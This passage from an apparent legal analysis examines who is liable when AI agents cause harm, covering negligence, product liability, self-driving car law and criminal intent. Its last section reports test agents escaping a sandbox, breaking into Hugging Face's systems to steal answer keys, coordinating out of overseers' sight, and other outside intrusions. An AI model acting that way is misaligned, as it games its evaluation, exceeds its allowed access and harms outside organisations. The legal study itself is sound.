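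The proposal fits the reasons courts give for vicarious liability. In *BXB*, Lord Burrows said the core idea is that whoever benefits from a person's work should bear the cost of wrongs committed in doing it. The facilities company benefits from the agent's work just as it would from a technician's. But Huberman has to treat the machine as a wrongdoer even though it owes nobody a duty. He does this by adopting an "intentional stance", a term from philosophy for describing a system as if it had beliefs and aims. A court might accept this as a useful fiction, but doing so would make new law.

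Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want the law to attribute an agent's conduct to humans without making the agent a person. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional, and argue that this achieves in practice what others hope personhood will achieve. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers the whole discussion of vicarious liability for AI "misplaced". In his view, current law treats AI agents as tools, and their autonomy is too limited to justify treating them as anything else.

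### Judging the agent's work by human standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe AI programs as agents that create risks but lack intentions. They would have courts judge the programs by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Where a rule requires an intention, they would have courts presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts. The humans and companies behind the program would be liable.

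Ayres and Balkin reason that the law sometimes considers a person's actual state of mind to protect human liberty. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation claims because people who fear lawsuits may not say valuable things. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits, so they conclude that people should not generally be able to "obtain a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human with an AI agent.

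That principle can be read in two ways. Suppose the panel in the warehouse has a label reading "Cold store: do not switch off", and the agent has a photograph of it. The company has tested the agent thoroughly and fitted every sensible lockout, but the agent ignores the label and cuts the circuit. No careful technician would have done that. The company is liable if the court judges the agent's act by a technician's standard and attributes it to the company, but not if the court judges only how carefully the company chose, tested and supervised the agent.

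Ayres and Balkin can be read either way. They compare a principal's responsibility for AI with an employer's liability for its employees, but for false statements by chatbots they ask whether the designers took reasonable care. Only the reading that judges the agent's own act prevents the company from reducing its liability by replacing the technician. That reading would give the tenant nearly everything that Huberman's proposal would, without calling the agent a wrongdoer.

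Neither approach would change how AI agents behave unless it changed what companies do, because a court order to pay damages can influence only the company. By contrast, an employer can threaten to dismiss a careless employee, who may also be personally liable. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for describing problems with AI agents, such as the principal's lack of information and the agent's discretion. But he warns that the usual remedies, including incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

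### What ordinary negligence leaves uncovered

Herbosch rejects vicarious liability but agrees that victims do not get enough protection. He works out which rules would give everyone involved the best incentives, then compares them with American law. Two of his examples are a doctor who relies on an AI agent that misreads a scan and a semi-autonomous car that hits a cyclist. The patient and the cyclist may not know that AI is involved, so making them bear the loss would not make them more careful. The vaccine tenant is in a similar position.

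Herbosch's ideal rule would make developers strictly liable for harm from their agents, with two exceptions. The first is harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, for which the deployer should be liable. The second is harm from agents whose benefits go largely to people who do not pay for them. Self-driving cars, for example, may make the roads safer for everybody, but if their makers had to pay for every accident without being rewarded for the accidents they prevent, they might build too few. Herbosch would spread those losses more widely, for instance through compulsory insurance.

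He finds that deployers are subject only to negligence law, which imposes no general duty of care covering every use of an agent. He would expect more of a deployer who knows more. For example, a doctor who understands a simple diagnostic tool and has been properly warned of its limits should face something close to strict liability for relying on it. Current law moves in that direction, but it never requires a deployer to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

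The careful company's agent in the previous section still had a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of spoiling the vaccines. If 50,000 warehouses used such agents, about one tenant a year would lose $400,000 and have no negligence claim. Strict liability would cost each company about $8 a year on average, and the company could easily insure against it. It would not make companies install precautions beyond those reasonable care already requires, though it might make them think harder about whether to use an agent at all. The main argument for strict liability here is that the company chose the risk and profits from it.

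### Duties that a company cannot hand over

In a few kinds of relationship, English law already makes an organisation liable for a contractor's carelessness even if the organisation did nothing wrong itself. It does this through non-delegable duties, which stay with an organisation even when it gives the work to somebody else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority had a non-delegable duty to the pupil and would be liable for any carelessness by the contractor.

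The taskforce applies this to a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic AI tool. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the trust could not defend itself against an injured patient's claim by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool, though it could ask the developer to contribute to the damages. Mishcon de Reya adds that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Because the trust itself owed the duty to the patient, the claim does not depend on whether a machine can commit a wrong.

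Liability is less certain if nobody was careless. In *Woodland*, the pupil still had to prove that the people running the lesson had been negligent. A non-delegable duty usually requires only that somebody take care. If a well-made tool misreads one scan in 100,000 and no human could have prevented the error, a court would have to decide whether it counts as a failure of care. The court could compare the tool with a competent radiologist, much as Ayres and Balkin suggest.

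Non-delegable duties are rare. They arise in places such as hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes, where people depend on an organisation for their safety, and employers owe a similar duty to their staff. Even a child in public care may not be owed one. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), the council was vicariously liable for abuse by foster parents but had not broken a non-delegable duty. The vaccine tenant, a business renting warehouse space, is much less vulnerable than a patient or a child, so it could probably not rely on such a duty.

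### Words, contracts and hiring decisions

Companies are less able to disown what their software says. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian case about the funeral discount, the airline blamed its chatbot and also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on another page that the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

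Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires fault, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's, but it did not decide whether an airline that had tested its chatbot properly would be liable. A company that breaks a promise in a contract, by contrast, is usually liable however careful it was.

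English law is likely to treat chatbots similarly. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that an organisation may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, or if it expressly or implicitly represents that the answers are accurate. They advise companies to warn users that the answers may be wrong. Such warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), in which ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the host's defamation claim, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings would not have taken the answer as fact. A Hamburg court was stricter in an interim order of September 2025, treating a false statement that Grok had posted about a campaign group as a statement by the chatbot's developer, xAI.

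An agent can also commit its principal to a contract. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware" of what they did. If the facilities company lets its agent order electricity and the agent signs up for an expensive tariff, the company cannot get out of the contract by showing that no employee read the terms. It does not matter whether anyone was careless, because the supplier is entitled to rely on what the company's ordering system appears to agree to.

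Contracts made by software are harder to judge when a legal rule depends on what a party knew. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in Singapore's highest court, arose from a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, the exchange stopped receiving outside market prices, and most of its orders disappeared. Its software then bought ether for some customers from B2C2, a trading firm, at about ten bitcoins each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

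Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 must have known it. No one at either firm knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned before the trades. He had set the extreme price as a fallback in case market data ran short. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit another trader's mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and believed such a trader would have seen an obvious error.

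The majority relied on the programs being deterministic and doing only what their programmers had told them to do. That reasoning is hard to apply to an AI agent. The warehouse agent might receive an offer of electricity at a hundredth of the normal price, note in its working text that the supplier has probably misplaced a decimal point, and accept. The developer might know nothing of the offer, and the energy manager might never see the note. If only human knowledge counted, nobody would then have known of the mistake, and the company could hold the supplier to the price. Lord Mance's test would let the supplier escape the contract, and so would a rule that attributed the agent's information to its principal. Either seems better than letting a company profit from a mistake because it had arranged for no employee to see it.

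In *Mobley v Workday*, a pending American case, the alleged agent is a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. The judge did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

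The ruling is compatible with the Restatement because Workday, unlike its software, is a legal person. The judge distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet program that only applies the filters an employer enters, because Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the hiring decision. The judge also thought that treating software decisions differently from human ones could seriously weaken discrimination law. The claims she allowed do not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, because a practice that unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful by itself.

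### Defective software in Europe and elsewhere

The European Union has chosen strict liability for manufacturers. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

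A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Other rules in the directive help victims obtain evidence and sometimes presume a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A developer in Europe can therefore gain little by arguing that the agent learned the dangerous behaviour by itself.

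Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a developer sells a safe agent in January, then sends out an update in March that makes it treat any steady use of electricity as waste, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the agent was safe in January.

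Unless a member state removes this defence, a manufacturer is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The factory in *Doughty* avoided liability on a similar argument, because nobody knew that the cover could make the bath erupt. The defence would be difficult to use for an agent's unexpected shortcuts, because researchers have described them many times.

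Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim also does not fall merely because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage along with the defect. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the agent defective, the victim can still recover full compensation from the developer. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award.

But most of this does not apply to the principal, because the directive imposes liability on manufacturers and, in some circumstances, on importers and other suppliers. A facilities company that only uses the agent is none of these, though a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer.

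The directive also leaves out many losses. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. They cannot claim for the defective product itself, or for property or data used only for professional purposes. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley. A family could claim against the developer if a defective agent switched off their kitchen freezer and their food spoiled, but a company that lost $400,000 of vaccines the same way could not.

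The tenant would do no better under English law, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive, also excludes damage to commercial property. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical object. In the United States, the vaccines might count as damaged property, but Herbosch explains that courts would usually treat a bad output as a design defect. The tenant would then have to show that the developer could reasonably have designed the agent differently, which is close to proving carelessness. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law imposes strict liability. He also suggests that, where a human could have done the work, courts consider whether the reasonable alternative was to use no AI at all.

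## Does more autonomy move responsibility from the user to the maker?

European product law puts some of the cost of defective software on the manufacturer. The facilities company would like a broader rule that shifts more responsibility from the customer to the developer as the agent does more by itself. Legislators have come closest to such a rule for self-driving cars.

### Who is supposed to be watching

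SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. A level 2 car handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person must take over when the car prompts them to. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within its operational design domain, which means the roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

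These levels are engineering categories and do not determine who is liable. But they suggest a possible legal line between level 2, where somebody has to watch the road, and level 3, where that person may look away until the car alerts them to take over.

### How the British Act moves responsibility

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for driving only when the government has approved a particular feature of a car, such as a motorway mode, for particular places and circumstances. The Act does not use numbered levels of automation.

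The government can authorise a car only if it concludes that the car can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Ministers judge its safety against published principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car travels legally if its risk of breaking traffic rules is acceptably low.

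Every authorised car must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, that answers for how the car drives. This company needs a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job, and it has general responsibility for keeping the car up to the required standard. A public register records its name. If nobody in the car is in charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems.

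The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" whenever the approved feature is driving. They commit no offence if the way the car drives breaks the law, such as by speeding or running a red light. In most other respects they still count as the driver, and the immunity does not cover their own condition, such as being drunk. The Act also makes it an offence to switch the feature on when any careful person would see that the car was in a dangerous state, perhaps because a sensor was hanging off.

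A car may have to hand control back, which it does by issuing a "transition demand". The government must set rules designed to ensure, as far as is practicable, that:

- the person can notice the demand, even if they have a disability;
- they have enough time to prepare and take over;
- the car keeps driving safely in the meantime;
- it gives another alert when the time runs out;
- it copes safely if the person never responds.

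Responsibility returns when the person takes control or when the time runs out, even if they are still asleep. But the rules require the car to cope safely then, and if it fails to, the person keeps the immunity for what results. Someone who grabs the wheel just before an unavoidable crash is also protected, if they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

The company also bears most of the risk of mistakes about the car's limits. If a motorway mode stays on in a village, the person keeps the immunity unless they deliberately interfered with the equipment or knew that somebody else had. However, a defendant who relies on the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, usually, that the takeover period had not ended.

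### What the company answers for

If an authorised car does something that would be an offence by a human driver, the Act treats the car as having committed a "traffic infraction". The government can then order the manufacturer or software developer to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but none of these measures convicts the company of dangerous driving. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the think tank Interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, therefore overstates what the Act does when it describes the company as directly liable for driving offences.

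The Act's criminal offences for companies mostly concern honesty. A company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it had to provide, commits a crime unless it took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the crime is also guilty. An individual offender can face up to 14 years in prison if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and somebody dies in such an incident.

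Suppose an ordinary car and an authorised self-driving car each run a red light and kill a pedestrian. The driver of the ordinary car might go to prison. The person in the driving seat of the self-driving car is immune, and if the company behind it has been honest with the government, the most it faces under the Act is a penalty, an order and the loss of its authorisation. So some of the driver's criminal responsibility disappears instead of passing to the company.

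Compensation is more secure. As Interface explains, an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the carmaker. The victim does not have to work out whether the software, the sensors or the person in the seat caused the crash.

### What is in force

Hardly any of the 2024 scheme operates yet. In June 2026, the official text of the Act showed sections 1 to 54 as not in force. These sections contain the authorisation process, the company's duties and the user's immunity. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) notes that the principles were still a draft in July, with a consultation running until September. The government aims to implement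 the Act in 2027, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

A few parts have started. Since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software, and since May the government has been able to grant permits for driverless taxi and bus services. From January 2027 companies may not advertise a vehicle to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. Simmons & Simmons explain the worry that, without this rule, drivers may misunderstand what they are still responsible for.

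London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British firm Wayve, began in September 2026 with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver, and nobody had used the new permits, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe.

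Uber's cars do not travel autonomously in the Act's sense because someone is watching the road, so the immunity would not protect their drivers even if it were in force. The Act shows how Parliament thinks responsibility should move, but it provides no evidence yet of how well the arrangement works.

### American drivers who were still in charge

American prosecutors have handled deaths involving self-driving cars under ordinary traffic and criminal law. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and brake if necessary, but investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly, and that Uber had disabled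 the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted, although several of Uber's decisions had contributed to the death.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when his car left a freeway near Los Angeles in December 2019, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

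Uber was testing a system that it hoped would eventually drive with nobody on board, whereas Autopilot is a level 2 system for ordinary motorists. Yet both prosecutions treated the person behind the wheel as responsible, because that person had accepted the role of watching, and this mattered more than how much the car could do.

In *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), a civil suit for damages, the jury held both the driver and the maker responsible for a fatal crash. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

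Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, which left the driver with the larger share. Tesla owed $42.6 million of the roughly $129 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

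Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was pending in the summer of 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups object to holding carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. That cap would reduce them to about $128 million.

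Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury which found the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for punishing Tesla so heavily. But the jury's percentages of fault only determine how compensation is divided. Punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still be the smaller cause of a crash. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, does bear on whether Tesla should be punished.

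Autopilot required McGee to watch the road, and he did not, but the jury still blamed Tesla for a third of the harm. Whatever happens on appeal, the verdict counts against the view that a maker's responsibility begins only where the user's ends. A maker can share responsibility at level 2, well below the level of autonomy at which the British Act excuses the driver.

### Levels for AI agents

Interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute would apply the lesson of the British Act to AI agents. They propose five levels, based on the range of tasks the agent handles, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Users would remain mostly liable at levels 1 and 2. Responsibility would begin to move at levels 3 and 4, and developers would bear more of it at level 5, where the agent needs very little human involvement. The brief is slightly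 inconsistent about level 3, which it elsewhere groups with the levels at which the user is in charge.

Courts would use the levels to decide what reasonable care requires of each party, and legislators might use them to decide where strict liability is appropriate. Interface also hopes to influence design. If the law required more care from the maker of a level 5 agent, developers might prefer to sell level 3 or 4 agents that ask for approval before they spend money.

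Interface adapted its table from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. Their scale measures how much control a developer has handed to the model. It runs from programs where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to programs where the model writes and runs new code by itself. They use the scale to argue that risks to people grow with autonomy, and do not try to allocate liability.

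Interface added the agent's access to the outside world and the user's role at each level, both of which Mitchell's table leaves out. The freezer case shows why access matters. An agent that can only choose circuits from a list can spoil $400,000 of vaccines, while one that writes and runs its own code inside a sealed test environment cannot, even though it would rank higher.

Even the fuller scheme is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. The facilities company might let its agent dim the corridor lights without asking, require it to ask before changing the ventilation, and allow it only to propose changes to tenants' circuits. The same software would then work at three levels within an hour, and somebody could move it to a fourth by changing a setting. The next day it might negotiate with an electricity supplier, a task nobody considered when choosing the levels.

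Driving is a single task, though a complicated one, with a few controls and a limited number of road types on which a regulator can test it. Interface concedes that cars work in a narrower domain than agents do. It also considers measuring an agent's autonomy an unsolved problem, because autonomy depends on the agent's tools and supervision as well as its abilities.

A partial solution is to assign the level of autonomy to a permission instead of a product. The company could list which circuits the agent may switch off on its own, at what hours and for how long. That would give the agent something like an operational design domain. A developer could test the agent within those limits and perhaps agree to answer for what it does there, but a sensible developer wouldn't accept that responsibility for a general instruction to cut the energy bill.

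The transition demand and the veto setting both give a human a limited time to respond. If nobody responds, an authorised car must reach a safe outcome, whereas the freezer agent takes silence as permission to cut the power. An agent that followed the Act's model would leave the circuit on.

### When responsibility moves and when it gets lost

Imagine two identical cars with the same software, of which the government has authorised only one. Each drives itself along the same motorway above the speed limit while the person in the driving seat reads a book. Once the Act is in force, the person in the authorised car will be immune from prosecution for speeding, but the person in the other car will not. Responsibility moves in the first case because a named company has accepted the role in advance and the government has checked that the company is fit for it. Autonomy cannot explain the difference,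 since both cars are equally autonomous.

Nobody has done this for the warehouse. As Interface acknowledges, AI agents have no authorisation scheme, so a customer has no official assurance that an agent is safe and must take more care in choosing one. The facilities company also set the terms on which the agent worked, which gave it far more control than someone reading in the driver's seat while the car drives itself.

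Like Steel, Interface warns that people could use AI to avoid liability. Users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents, believing they would be "off the hook", so Interface argues that neither users nor developers should escape liability entirely. That is sensible, but it makes the slogan that responsibility moves from user to developer less accurate. The developer may gain responsibility as the agent becomes more autonomous, while the company using the agent remains responsible for choosing to use it that way.

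Cases are harder when each party can blame another. The developer could say that the company never identified the freezer. The company could reply that a competent agent would have asked what the circuit fed. A third firm may have adapted the developer's model for use in buildings, and it could blame both of them. The taskforce expects that a developer, a deployer or both will usually be liable, but the tenant cannot tell from that which of them to sue.

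Suppose a court finds all three careless and assigns 50% of the fault to the company, 30% to the developer and 20% to the third firm, which has since gone bankrupt. Under Florida's rule, a careless defendant generally pays only its own share, which is why Tesla owed a third of the compensation in *Benavides*. The tenant would then collect only $320,000, because the bankrupt firm cannot pay its share. In England, parties liable for the same damage are each normally liable for all of it, so the tenant could recover the full $400,000 from the company and leave it to pursue the others. In both places the court has assigned responsibility for the whole loss, but in Florida the tenant is not fully compensated.

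That example also assumes that the tenant can prove who was careless. If nobody can tell whether the developer's update or the company's settings removed the freezer from a list of protected circuits, the claim might fail against both, even though one of them must have done it. Interface proposes often holding the firms behind an agent jointly responsible, so that victims would not have to identify the one at fault. This would help if the uncertainty were between the developer and the firm that adapted its model, but not if it were between either of them and the company that used the agent.

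The British Act deals better with driverless taxis, where the self-driving company and the licensed operator might blame each other. The company avoids a penalty for a traffic infraction only if the operator's failure was the *whole* cause, so it remains responsible if both contributed.

A developer could take on a similar role by contract. It might promise the facilities company that it will pay for any damage the agent does while switching the listed circuits, and buy insurance to back the promise. But their contract cannot take away the tenant's right to sue the facilities company for carelessness. Parliament could excuse the person in the driving seat because its laws bind everyone and because it had already arranged for an insurer to pay the victim. Two businesses can only agree which of them will bear the loss. If the developer fails to pay, the facilities company still owes the tenant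 whatever the court has awarded.

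## Who answers when an agent breaks in somewhere and nobody ordered it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and no statute like the British Act had named anyone in advance to answer for it. Prosecutors could have charged human intruders with a crime, but it is unclear whether anyone committed one when the agents broke in.

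### From the first warnings to the discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its released models for dangerous hacking. One of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with those filters on. The other, a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work well with other agents, did most of what followed. OpenAI meant the test to run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet.

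On 8 July agents found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they used exposed login details and security flaws to get into its live systems. They gained administrator control of some of those systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes the intrusion as stealing the answer key because that was the most efficient way to get a high score.

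Roughly 700 agents coordinated their work, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

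Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent had carried it out, but not whose model the agent used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigated and on 20 July recognised the agents as their own, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended.

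OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

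Anthropic then reviewed records of its own security tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three outside organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no connection.

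More incidents became known in the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The first two involved OpenAI's agents, and the third involved an Anthropic model.

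### What counts as a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. A person *intends* a result if they act to bring it about. Since *R v Woollin* (1998), English juries may also find intention if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew that. A person is *reckless* if they see a risk and take it without good reason. They can be *negligent* without having seen the risk. *Knowledge* usually concerns facts, such as whether a computer's owner has given anyone permission to use it.

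Suppose the warehouse agent lowers the electricity bill by breaking into the supplier's billing system. The energy manager intended this if he told the agent to do it. He was reckless if he had seen it try something similar and let it continue because he wanted the savings. If he never considered the possibility, he was at most negligent, which may be enough for a damages claim but not for most crimes.

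A manager could not protect himself by taking steps to avoid learning about an agent's break-ins. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who suspected the break-ins and turned off the agent's activity reports might therefore count as knowing about them, but one who merely never read the reports would not.

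In the Hugging Face case, the agents behaved as though they meant to get in, but they have no legal personality, so they can't be charged. A prosecutor could charge OpenAI or its staff, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone there wanted the agents to enter another company's systems.

If OpenAI had hired 700 human hackers for the same exercise and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers, each of them would probably have committed a crime. OpenAI might have been guilty as well, because American federal courts can convict a company of a crime that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. When software replaces the hackers, there are no individual offenders, and therefore no crime of theirs to attribute to the company.

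The false report to the Philadelphia police raises the same problem. A false report is normally a crime only if the person making it knows it is false, and perhaps no person knew this report existed.

### What the American and British statutes require

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 each contain several offences. The main ones that a prosecutor might consider here are:

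| Offence | What the person must intend or know about the access or act | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| US, obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed |
| US, sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission | Intention |
| US, reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
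| US, damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | None needed |
| UK, unauthorised access, section 1 | Intent to gain access, knowing it is unauthorised | No damage needed |
| UK, impairing a computer, section 3 | Knowing that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |

Both statutes require only recklessness, or even less, about the damage, but someone must still mean to get into a computer without permission, or know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised.

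Under section 1 of the British Act, the intent doesn't have to be aimed at a particular computer. A person who tells an agent to get into whichever hospital it can is guilty even if they never learn which hospital it chose. But Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone at OpenAI intended any unauthorised access, and sees a possible gap in the law where a company was only negligent or reckless in designing, containing or deploying a system.

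Section 3 does little to narrow that gap. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless about the harm their agents could do, but a prosecutor would also have to identify an unauthorised act and prove that the defendant knew it was unauthorised. The staff were presumably authorised to start a test on OpenAI's own machines, and they did not know about the unauthorised break-in.

### The worm and the car update

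The nearest American precedent concerns a much simpler program. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor the security of connected computers was without damaging them. The worm was supposed to check whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report that they did, so he made the worm copy itself one time in seven even when a computer reported having a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped working. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

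A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the American statute, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the word "intentionally" applied only to the access, so the government only had to prove that Morris meant the worm to enter computers he had no right to use.

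Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the worm caused its damage without further direction from its creator. Morris did not choose the individual machines, and he lost control of the program soon after releasing it, but neither fact excused him. This helps prosecutors because it means a person can access a computer through software that acts by itself, hours later and in places its author never thought of.

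But Morris designed the worm to get into other people's computers. OpenAI told its agents to attack the targets in a test, and they attacked somebody else. *Morris* rules out the defence "I didn't mean the damage" but not "I didn't mean the access", which is the defence OpenAI would use.

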